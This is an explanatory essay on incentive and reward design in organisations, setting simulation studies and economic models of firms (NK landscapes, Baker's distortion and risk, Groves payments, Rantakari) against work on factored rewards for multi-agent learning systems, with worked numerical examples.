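Under departmental incentives, when managers compare every option, about 32 per cent of these landscapes have no equilibrium, even though the average number of equilibria is one. Where an equilibrium exists, managers who move at the same time can still keep missing it. Under firm-wide incentives, as under any factored reward, there is always at least one equilibrium.

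The equilibria that departmental managers do find have a slightly higher expected performance (0.74) than those of firm-wide managers who compare all their options (0.70). Departmental managers settle on a combination only if it passes two separate tests, and few mediocre ones do. Under firm-wide incentives, managers can settle on more combinations, including more poor ones. *Balancing Search and Stability* describes this tension between searching widely enough to find a good set of decisions and stopping once the firm has found one.

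### Aligned intentions, uncoordinated actions

Firm-wide incentives make each manager's reward equal to G, so they pass the sign test. But in the simulation they could do worse than departmental incentives when nobody reviewed the managers' choices. Rivkin and Siggelkow argue that firm-wide incentives align the managers' intentions but not their actions. As in the bar problem, the sign test covers only changes by one agent while the others' actions stay fixed.

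Suppose a product's price barely covers its cost. Sales can raise the price, or the factory can use a cheaper material. Either change alone restores the margin and loses few customers, but making both drives most customers away.

| Price | Material | Sales's result | Factory's result | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| higher | old | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| old | cheaper | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
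| higher | cheaper | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

With firm-wide incentives, the factory manager sees that switching material would raise the firm's result from 0.50 to 0.60, and the sales manager sees that changing the price would do the same. Both act, and the result falls to 0.40. Each then sees that going back would raise it to 0.60, so both go back, and the firm alternates between 0.50 and 0.40. With departmental incentives, only the factory gains by acting, so it switches material, sales leaves the price alone, and the firm settles at 0.60. Departmental incentives are less aligned with the firm's result, but they do better here because they give only one manager a reason to change anything.

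The same thing happens on a larger scale in the fully interacting landscape. The best of a manager's seven alternatives would give the firm an average performance of about 0.66 if the other department changed nothing. If both managers adopt their best alternatives at once, the firm ends up with a combination that neither of them examined, and its expected performance is 0.50, the same as for a random choice.

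A chief executive who compares the proposals can prevent this by accepting only one. In the price and material example, this review raises the firm with firm-wide incentives from an average of 0.45 to 0.60. It adds nothing under departmental incentives, because that firm reaches 0.60 without it. *Balancing Search and Stability* likewise qualifies the common view that firm-wide incentives and capable subordinates make oversight from the top less valuable.

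Review may also help less under departmental incentives because the chief executive can approve only what the managers propose. If the firm in the earlier example starts with promotions and the large line, it could gain by dropping the promotions, but sales will never propose that. The factory proposes the small line, which the chief executive rejects because it would lower the firm's result from 0.60 to 0.40, so the firm stays at 0.60. With firm-wide incentives, sales would propose ending the promotions, and the firm would reach 0.65.

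Review can also hurt performance, and Rivkin and Siggelkow identify circumstances in which a hierarchy leads to worse results in the long run. A reviewer who rejects every change that lowers G will sometimes reject one that would have led to a much better combination later. The departments can then get stuck in a poor combination, just as learning agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium that no factored reward can remove.

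### Speed and breadth of search

Siggelkow and Rivkin's *Speed and Search* (2005) also simulates firms with several departments, to study which kinds of firm cope best with which environments. In a turbulent environment, the landscape keeps changing, so a firm has to improve quickly before its gains lose their value. In a complex one, decisions interact heavily, so a firm has to search broadly to avoid settling on a poor peak. A firm that faces both has to balance speed and breadth. Different formal designs suit the three cases.

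The effect of a given design on speed often depended on small details of what department heads could do, such as whether they could withhold options from their superiors, set the agenda, veto plans for the whole firm or act alone. Ample processing power at the bottom of the firm could slow its improvement and narrow its search, contrary to the usual view that capable subordinates make a firm quick.

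For example, suppose a department head can forward one proposal per period to the chief executive. One option would raise the department's result by 0.05 and the firm's by 0.04, and another would raise the department's result by 0.10 but lower the firm's by 0.03. A head who notices only the first option forwards it, the chief executive accepts, and the firm improves. A head who notices both forwards the second, which the chief executive rejects, and if nothing else changes, this repeats in the next period. With a factored reward, the head would forward the option that is better for the firm, so noticing more options could help the firm.

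The 2006 paper by Rivkin and Siggelkow connects the simulations to three companies. The discount broker Schwab started its online business as an independent subsidiary and later merged it back into the firm. They argue that this may have been an effective sequence, rather than the correction of a mistake, because it allowed a period of broad search before the firm committed itself. Toyota leaves overlaps between departments in vehicle development where it could have separated the decisions cleanly. At an American industrial computing company, senior executives set off a burst of innovation by restricting how far their subordinates explored. All three arrangements might keep a firm from settling too early, though we cannot judge how common the effect is from cases chosen to fit a model.

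Schwab's sequence resembles the schedule OpenAI used to train its Dota 2 team, which began with mostly individual rewards and moved towards shared ones. OpenAI started this way to give its untrained agents a less noisy signal, whereas Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulated firms gain from early decentralisation because it keeps them from stopping on a low peak.

### Why learnability plays no part in these simulations

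In the 2003 simulation, managers see exactly what an alternative would do to their own department and to the firm if the other department changed nothing. The variance in the denominator of the 2003 learnability formula is therefore zero for both the departmental and the firm-wide reward. A manager with firm-wide incentives can judge a single change as accurately as one with departmental incentives, so the main weakness of the team reward in Wolpert and Tumer's experiments is absent here.

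Departmental incentives still produce more movement, for two reasons. First, managers rewarded on their own department's result find more changes attractive. In the fully interacting landscape, with both departments at 0.7, a random alternative improves a department's own result about 12 per cent of the time but the whole firm's result only 4.5 per cent of the time. Second, departments move simultaneously, so each keeps changing the conditions under which the other made its choice.

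Departmental incentives may make a firm fast in the sense that it changes its decisions more often, without making it improve any faster, because three quarters of the changes its managers would welcome at that point lower G. The bar's local reward was fast in a different sense, because agents could easily learn from it. Simulations in which managers see everything exactly don't test whether departmental measures are easier for real people to learn from.

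### Learning from a shared result

A manager who tries something has to guess how much of the change in the year's figures was due to the other department. *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team* (Lounamaa and March, 1987) modelled this problem more than ten years before the NASA work. In its model, two team members each revise their beliefs about the other from experience while a coordinator adjusts a control variable.

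In Lounamaa and March's model, learning improved the team's performance considerably, but it could be confounded when members misattributed results, misread their experience, or learned at the same time as each other and the coordinator. Lounamaa and March suggest slowing the rate of learning, having fewer people change their behaviour at the same time, and adjusting the size of the changes. Tumer and Wolpert later similarly switched 100 agents from random choices to learning, four agents at a time.

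The price and material example shows how much simultaneous experiments matter. Suppose sales compares the firm's average result at the old price and at the higher price, while the factory tries the cheaper material in randomly chosen periods.

| How often the factory tries the cheaper material | Average result, higher price | Average result, old price | Learnability | Trials of each price needed |
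|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.60 | 0.50 | unlimited | 1 |
| 10 per cent of periods | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 25 per cent | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.37 | 41 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.55 | favours the old price | |

With one trial per quarter, 41 trials of each price would take about twenty years. If the factory experiments more than a third of the time, sales will conclude that the higher price is a bad idea, and the factory will conclude the same about its new material if sales experiments that often. Each conclusion is correct only while the other department is experimenting. Both departments then return to their old ways, and the firm stays at 0.50, when either change alone would have given 0.60.

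Even when the factory experiments only 10 per cent of the time, a sales manager who tries each price once will get a worse result from the better price one time in ten. *Cautious Exploitation* treats this as a general difficulty in management. Even a very effective process sometimes produces a disappointing outcome, so a firm has to persist with good alternatives as well as discover them.

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, call this situation *coupled learning*, because what one person learns from a trial depends on what the others were trying at the same time. They criticise the 2003 and 2005 simulations for separating search from coordination, since the managers search and the superior then accepts or rejects the results. In a product team the two are hard to separate, because a designer can learn whether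 a module is good only from a product that contains everyone else's current attempts.

They also separate two properties that the NK model mixes. In one kind of problem, all the good combinations are equally good, and people only need to agree on one of them. In another, the options differ in value, but nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's choice. Most firms probably face both difficulties, and earlier models of learning under both had mostly dealt with pairs of people.

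Koçak and colleagues simulated groups of reinforcement learners in three arrangements. Members of a "crowd" learned only from their own experience. Members of a flat team influenced each other's beliefs equally, and in a hierarchical team the leader's beliefs carried more weight. The leader knew no more than the others and could not give orders, and the model did not include pay, so the differences between the arrangements came only from how beliefs spread.

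Groups that shared beliefs were less likely than the crowd to settle too early on whatever their members had happened to experience. But flat teams often explored too much and struggled to stay with a good combination. In hierarchical teams, influential members changed their actions less often than the people they influenced. This reduced uncoordinated experiments, much as an agent becomes easier to learn alongside when it stops exploring. Hierarchical teams reached satisfactory results sooner but risked missing the best one.

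This result matters for reward design because the reward did not contribute to it. In Wolpert's terms, sharing beliefs changes the agent's worldview, the information it uses to choose an action. A firm that cannot make its shared result less noisy may be able to tell its managers more about what the others are about to do. Koçak and colleagues cite earlier work on pairs by Knudsen and Srikanth, in which communication reduced mutual confusion, but communicating more than moderately often led both partners to settle too soon on a narrow part of the landscape.

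### Rewarding only some of the goals

So far the firm has had one number to maximise, but real firms usually have many, such as market share, profit margin, quality and customer satisfaction. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) cites Marshall Meyer's observation that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. These goals are often only weakly correlated, and some conflict. Pursuing them all is difficult even if everyone wants the firm to succeed and has the same information, since a single manager with no colleagues would face the same problem.

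Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that managers cannot trade a loss on one goal against a gain on another. In their simulations, giving such managers many weakly correlated goals produced a "performance freeze". The managers could not find changes that improved every goal, so they kept the status quo. The freeze occurred even when employees' tasks were independent, and it got worse as tasks became more interdependent.

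Changes that raise every goal quickly become rare as the number of goals grows. As a rough calculation, suppose a change is equally likely to raise or lower each goal, independently of the others. It then has a one in 32 chance of raising five goals at once. A manager with seven alternatives has about a 20 per cent chance of finding one that does, compared with 99 per cent if only one goal counts. With fifty goals, only about one change in 10<sup>15</sup> would raise them all.

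In the simulations, the firm did better when it rewarded only one goal, gave different departments different goals, or rewarded one goal and changed it from time to time. Performance improved on the full set of goals, including those the firm did not reward. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that managers with limited ability to weigh options do better with an incomplete statement of what the firm wants.

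Rewarding only one of five goals gives up a good deal of alignment. If the five matter equally and vary independently, a change that raises one of them raises their total in only about 65 per cent of cases. A manager who makes changes that raise the rewarded goal will still improve the total on average, at least while the other goals are at ordinary levels, but would rarely act if every change had to improve all five. As the neglected goals reach good levels, a random change becomes more likely to damage them, as happened with the neglected department in the NK landscape. Rotating which goal is rewarded is one way to limit the damage.

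The freeze depends on managers being unable to make trade-offs. If the firm could say how many points of quality one point of market share is worth, managers would have a single G again, and they could accept a change that raised the total even if some goals fell. The partial reward therefore makes up for the lack of an exchange rate between goals. It doesn't make measurements of the goals less noisy or reduce conflicts between different departments' goals.

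Some evidence from real firms suggests that how easily a firm handles several goals depends on how it is organised. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, reports that firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay handle several goals more easily than firms that coordinate mainly through information technology. For companies with both a commercial and a social purpose, it recommends integration when one activity creates both kinds of value and specialised units when separate activities create them. Similarly, in the NK model, units whose activities do not affect each other can each pursue their own result without lowering the others', but when one activity produces both values, any way of dividing it between units makes their decisions interact.

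## Choosing pay measures that are neither distorted nor too noisy

Tumer and Wolpert compare a well-designed collective to a well-run company. The global objective is the company's bottom line, the agents are its employees, and each private reward is an employee's pay package. A chief executive who wants factored rewards might give employees stock options, so that whatever raises the share price also benefits them. Tumer and Wolpert add that options usually work better in small companies than in large ones. They attribute this to learnability, since an employee of a large company can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

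They cite no data for this, and their explanation is probably incomplete. Suppose a company's value varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and one employee can raise it by $100,000. If the company is worth $5 million, the learnability of its value is about 0.07, and by the earlier rule the employee would need about 1,200 yearly trials of each option. If it is worth $5 billion, learnability is a thousand times lower. Employees of either company can learn almost nothing from the share price alone, so they have to work out what helps by other means. But an employee of the larger company usually also owns a smaller fraction of it, so gains less from the same $100,000. That weakens the incentive even for someone who knows exactly what their work is worth.

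### Distortion and risk

Economists who study pay arrived at a similar pair of criteria, though their older models considered only noise. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes the standard version, in which an employee makes a single kind of effort and the firm observes output that also depends on luck. A higher bonus rate makes the employee work harder but also makes their income less certain, so the firm chooses a rate between zero, which amounts to a fixed salary, and the full value of output.

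As Gibbons points out, that model can't describe a firm that pays for the wrong thing. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. To describe such cases, economists needed a model with more than one task.

Suppose a manager divides their effort between selling, a<sub>1</sub>, and helping another division, a<sub>2</sub>. The manager's contribution to the company, y, and the performance measure that determines the bonus, p, are

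y = f<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + luck

p = g<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + noise

Each f is the value of a task to the company, and each g is the task's effect on the measure p. The manager receives a salary plus b times p, and their cost of effort is (a<sub>1</sub>² + a<sub>2</sub>²)/2. They therefore choose a<sub>1</sub> = b·g<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> = b·g<sub>2</sub>, so how they divide their effort depends only on the measure, and the bonus rate b changes only how much effort they make.

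If the noise has variance σ² and r expresses how much the manager dislikes risk, the firm has to add r·b²σ²/2 to the salary to make up for the uncertain bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the bonus rate that is best for the firm and the manager together:

b = (f<sub>1</sub>g<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>g<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (g<sub>1</sub>² + g<sub>2</sub>² + rσ²)

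Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. *Distortion* is the angle θ between the list of values (f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>) and the list of effects on the measure (g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>). *Risk* is the noise in the measure. In 1994, the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie had drawn much the same distinction between a measure's *congruity* with the firm's goal and its *precision*.

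The link to Wolpert and Tumer's criteria becomes clear if we rearrange the formula. Let |g| be the length of the list of effects, √(g<sub>1</sub>² + g<sub>2</sub>²), and let Λ = |g|/σ. By the 2003 formula, Λ is the learnability of one extra unit of effort, divided between the tasks in the proportions that the measure rewards. With the best bonus rate, the firm and the manager together get this share of the most they could achieve with a perfect measure:

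cos²θ ÷ (1 + r/Λ²)

The numerator depends only on distortion and the denominator only on risk. Distortion also determines the degree of factoredness, which is the probability that the measure and the contribution move the same way when the manager changes their effort in a random direction. This probability is 1 − θ/180°.

Suppose the company values both tasks equally (f<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>2</sub> = 1), r is 1, and the company can choose among three measures. The manager's own sales figure doesn't reflect help given to the other division, the division's profit reflects half the value of that help, and the company's profit reflects all of it.

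| Measure | g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub> | Noise variance | Degree of factoredness | Learnability | Best bonus rate | Share of best result | Share if the manager doesn't mind risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sales | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 45% | 50% |
| Division's profit | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 0.86 | 64% | 90% |
| Company's profit | 1, 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 17% | 100% |

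The division's profit is the best single measure here, although it is neither the best aligned nor the least noisy. A bonus rate of 1 on the company's profit would lead the manager to put the right effort into both tasks. But the company would have to pay 5 extra to compensate the manager for the risk, and the manager's work is worth at most 1 after the cost of effort.

### What makes a measure good

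The measure most closely correlated with the company's success is not always the best one for setting pay. Gibbons describes Baker's argument for this. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, but earnings reflect only the short-run effects of the manager's actions, so a manager paid on earnings would neglect the long run. Such shared movements don't affect the sign test for factoredness, because it varies only the agent's own action.

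If the business cycle causes much of the noise, the company can subtract its effect. Suppose the cycle accounts for 8 of the 10 units of variance in the company's profit, and an index of competitors' profits tracks that effect exactly. Subtracting the index raises the company's result from 17 to 50 per cent of the best possible. The manager can't influence the index, so subtracting it leaves the measure as well aligned as before, as with a difference reward.

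The angle is a less reliable guide when some tasks take more effort than others. Budde points out that published measures of congruity assume independent tasks with equal marginal costs. If a unit of help takes the manager four times as much effort as a unit of selling, the best plan includes much less help. Paying a risk-neutral manager on sales alone then achieves 80 per cent of the best result instead of 50, even though the angle is the same.

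A firm can also deal with distortion by choosing whom to hire. Chaigneau (2026) argues that firms do best to hire managers who care about whatever the firm measures poorly, and then to tie their pay strongly to what it measures well. This could explain why some companies that stress their environmental and social goals hire chief executives who share those goals, but tie little of their pay to meeting them. In the example, a manager who values helping the other division as much as the company does could safely receive a high bonus on sales.

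Dropping a distorted measure from the pay formula may not remove its influence. Kaarbøe and Olsen describe a school system that tests its pupils but doesn't pay teachers by the scores. Teachers may still teach to the test if good scores persuade the school that the teachers are talented, and it later gives them a higher salary or a better class.

### Two kinds of harm from noise

Noise does harm for different reasons in the two theories. In Baker's model, the manager already knows how effort affects the measure and chooses the best effort before the noise occurs, so noise matters only if the manager dislikes an uncertain income. In the last column of the table, where the manager is indifferent to risk, the noisiest measure gives a perfect result. Wolpert and Tumer's agents have no such attitude to risk. Noise harms them because they can't tell which of their actions raised the reward.

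To learn by trial and error whether an extra unit of effort is worthwhile, the manager in the example would need one trial of each option with the sales figure, three with the division's profit and 27 with the company's profit. At one trial a year, learning from the company's profit would take decades, which is too long to be practical even for a manager who doesn't mind risk.

Reducing a manager's risk and improving learnability also take different remedies. Lowering the bonus rate reduces risk but shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion, so learnability doesn't change. Telling managers what the other divisions did makes the result easier to interpret but leaves their pay just as uncertain.

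If noise makes performance pay expensive, firms in more uncertain settings should use less of it, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research has not confirmed this. It suggests that firms in uncertain settings often don't know what their employees should be doing, so they leave the decisions to them and pay for results. In more predictable settings, firms can tell employees what to do and check that they do it.

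### Free-riding

A third problem, that sharing output weakens each person's incentive to work, would remain even if the measure were perfectly aligned and free of noise. Suppose twenty people work on a joint product, and each chooses an amount of effort a at a personal cost of a²/2. The output is the sum of their efforts. The group does best if everyone contributes 1, which leaves each person 0.5 better off after the cost of effort. If they divide the output equally, each person receives only a twentieth of what their own effort adds and therefore contributes only 0.05. Everyone ends up about 0.05 better off, about a tenth of what they could have had.

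Everyone in this team knows what their effort achieves, but they *free-ride*. Each leaves the work to the others because most of the benefit of their own work would go to the rest of the team. In a collective of programs, the designer can give every agent the whole of G, because G is a number and can be copied. A twentieth of G would also work, because it ranks the agent's actions in the same order. People also weigh their reward against the effort it takes, so the size of the reward matters as well as the ranking.

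Bengt Holmström showed in 1982, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, that a team can't solve this problem by dividing its output differently. For all twenty people to have the right incentive, each one's pay must rise by 1 when output rises by 1. Total pay then rises by 20, but there is only 1 more to divide. This works only if someone outside the team, whom economists call the *budget breaker*, covers the difference.

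In the example, an outsider could pay each member the whole output minus 19. When everyone contributes 1, output is 20, each member receives 1, and the outsider breaks even. If one member contributes nothing, output falls to 19 and nobody is paid. This rule gives each member the right incentive, but the outsider keeps all 19 when someone contributes nothing, and so would gain by bribing a member to do that. Bad luck that lowered output by 1 would also leave everyone unpaid.

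If the firm can measure what each person adds, it can pay them for that instead. Because efforts add up here, each person's difference reward is their own contribution, and the payments sum to the output. But Corts (2007) finds that team pay does better than individual pay when individual measures would badly distort how people divide their effort between tasks, or when the extra risk from depending on colleagues is not too costly. Corts also cites a study of American clothing manufacturers, which found that 98 per cent of firms with traditional assembly lines paid individual piece rates.

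### Groves payments

When the contributions don't simply add up, the economists' counterpart of the difference reward is the *Groves payment*. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers a conglomerate of largely independent units. The head of the conglomerate sets pay rules to get the units' managers to report accurate information and make good decisions. Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, study the same problem for decisions that affect several divisions, such as pricing, the allocation of funds and spending on company-wide research.

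Headquarters asks every division to forecast its profit under each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The scheme then judges manager i by

M<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> + (sum of the other divisions' forecasts for the chosen option) − A<sub>i</sub>

V<sub>i</sub> is the profit that division i actually makes, and A<sub>i</sub> is any amount that manager i can't affect. If the forecasts are accurate, the first two terms add up to the company's profit, so M<sub>i</sub> is a difference reward. If A<sub>i</sub> is the highest total profit the other divisions could make without division i, M<sub>i</sub> is close to the Wonderful Life reward with division i clamped to absence, except that headquarters chooses the best option again for the remaining divisions.

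Suppose headquarters is considering an advertising campaign that costs 10 and would help two divisions. If managers care only about their own division's profit and their divisions pay nothing for the campaign, they have a reason to exaggerate its benefits. A manager whose division would gain 3 might claim 8. If the other division would really gain 6, headquarters will then spend 10 to gain 9. Under the Groves payment, the exaggeration would give the manager 3 + 6 − 10 = −1, while an honest forecast would stop the campaign and give 0.

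*The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* compares the Groves scheme with sharing profit among the managers. If managers don't mind effort, honest reporting is best for each manager under the Groves scheme, whatever the others report. Under profit sharing, honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is best for each manager if the others are honest too.

Suppose the second manager in the example claims 9 instead of 6. The first manager's honest forecast of 3 would now bring the total to 12, and the campaign would go ahead at a loss of 1. A manager paid a share of the company's profit would do better to claim 0 and stop it. Under the Groves payment, the first manager's result includes the claimed 9, so he earns 3 + 9 − 10 = 2 by being honest and nothing by claiming 0. The second manager loses by lying, with 6 + 3 − 10 = −1. In the terms used for difference rewards, the forecasts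 keep each manager's reward aligned with the total headquarters is trying to maximise, even when a false forecast makes that total wrong.

### Why firms rarely pay this way

Groves payments require a lot of information because every division has to forecast its profit for every option, including those that headquarters will reject. Nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the rejected options were accurate. Unlike the designer of a simulated bar, headquarters has only its managers' opinions about what would have happened under those options.

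The payments also don't add up to the company's profit. Suppose the campaign costs 10 and is worth 8 to one division and 6 to the other, so the company gains 4. The campaign isn't worth its cost to either division alone, so A<sub>i</sub> is zero for both. Each manager's result is then 8 + 6 − 10 = 4, and the two results total 8, twice the company's gain.

Owners can act as the budget breaker by paying each manager a small percentage of the result, which doesn't change how the result ranks the options. But at 1 per cent, a manager receives only 1 per cent of the value of any extra effort, so the free-riding problem returns. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* extends the scheme to managers who dislike effort, but it assumes no uncertainty and that headquarters maximises profit before paying the managers, whereas real owners care about what is left afterwards. Cohen and Loeb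 (1987), in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation*, analyse a similar company in which the managers' pay counts as a cost.

Managers can also game the baseline. The rule that manager i can't affect A<sub>i</sub> is easy to write into a program but hard to enforce among colleagues. In the campaign example, the managers could agree to add 10 to both forecasts, since neither loses anything by exaggerating for the other's benefit. The campaign still goes ahead, but the first manager's result rises from 4 to 8 and the second's from 4 to 6. Each baseline also rises, because either division now appears able to justify the campaign alone, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

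Simpler baselines can also depend on the agent's own earlier actions, which is the problem effect sets were meant to prevent. Gibbons recalls that H.J. Heinz once paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers had influenced the previous year's earnings, which served as the baseline. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the firm. Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss the related *ratchet effect*, in which good results this year raise next year's standard, so managers have less reason to do well now.

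*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* makes a more basic criticism of these models. If managers don't care how headquarters divides its resources, they have no reason to lie, so headquarters can simply ask them for the truth. Much of the literature at the time gave managers no reason to care. A Groves payment is worthwhile only when managers have something to gain from a bad decision, such as a larger division or an easier job, and the model should then include those motives.

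### Volatile and stable settings

Most companies use a simpler formula that mixes a division's profit with the company's. Rantakari (2010), in *Organizational Design and Environmental Volatility*, studies how the right mixture depends on the firm's surroundings. The model has two divisions, each with a local condition θ<sub>i</sub>, such as local taste, that determines the best decision for its own market. If the weight on local fit is set to 1, division i's profit is

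V<sub>i</sub> = K(β) − β(d<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>j</sub>)² − (θ<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>)²

Here d<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>j</sub> are the two divisions' decisions, and β is how tightly the firm integrates its operations, for instance by sharing factories or components. Integration saves K(β) but makes it more costly for the divisions' decisions to differ. Each manager receives a fixed amount plus (1 − s) times their own division's profit and s times the other's. At s = 0 the variable part of a manager's pay depends only on their own division's profit, and at s = 1/2 it depends only on the company's total profit.

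Suppose the managers know that the best local decisions are 1 and −1, and each chooses for their own division. With β = 1, managers paid by division choose 1/3 and −1/3, although the company would do best with 0.2 and −0.2. The company loses 0.18 as a result. With β = 0.1, it loses only 0.04 under the same pay. When the divisions barely depend on each other, a divisional reward is nearly factored, as in the simulated departments.

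Managers also have to put effort into learning their local conditions. If the divisions are independent (β = 0) and the best local decision varies with a variance of 3, this information is worth 3 to the company on average. A manager paid by division receives all of that gain, while one paid on the company's total receives half. If the effort costs the manager 2, only the manager paid by division will make it. In a calm market, where the variance is 1/3, the information is worth only 1/3, which is less than the effort costs.

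Rantakari concludes that firms in volatile settings do best with loosely connected operations, local decisions and pay based mostly on each division's results. Firms in stable settings do best with tightly integrated operations and pay based on the whole firm's results, typically with central decisions. Volatility matters mainly because it makes looser links between divisions more beneficial, and looser links make local decisions and divisional pay more suitable. A firm that responds to volatility only by handing decisions to its divisions will do worse than if it had changed nothing.

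This result does not depend on learnability or risk. Rantakari's managers are indifferent to risk and know exactly how their pay works, and the case for divisional pay rests on motivating effort. As Rantakari notes, it also depends on the absence of a budget breaker, an outsider who could pay each manager the company's whole profit minus a fixed fee. With a budget breaker, both managers would have full incentives to gather information and to coordinate, so the firm would not have to choose between the two.

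Rantakari gives the engineering company Brown-Boveri as an example of changing one part of the design without the others. In the 1970s, the company tried to rationalise production across countries but kept judging its managers in Germany and France by their own short-term results. These managers had little reason to help their colleagues in Italy, and they ignored the joint plan.
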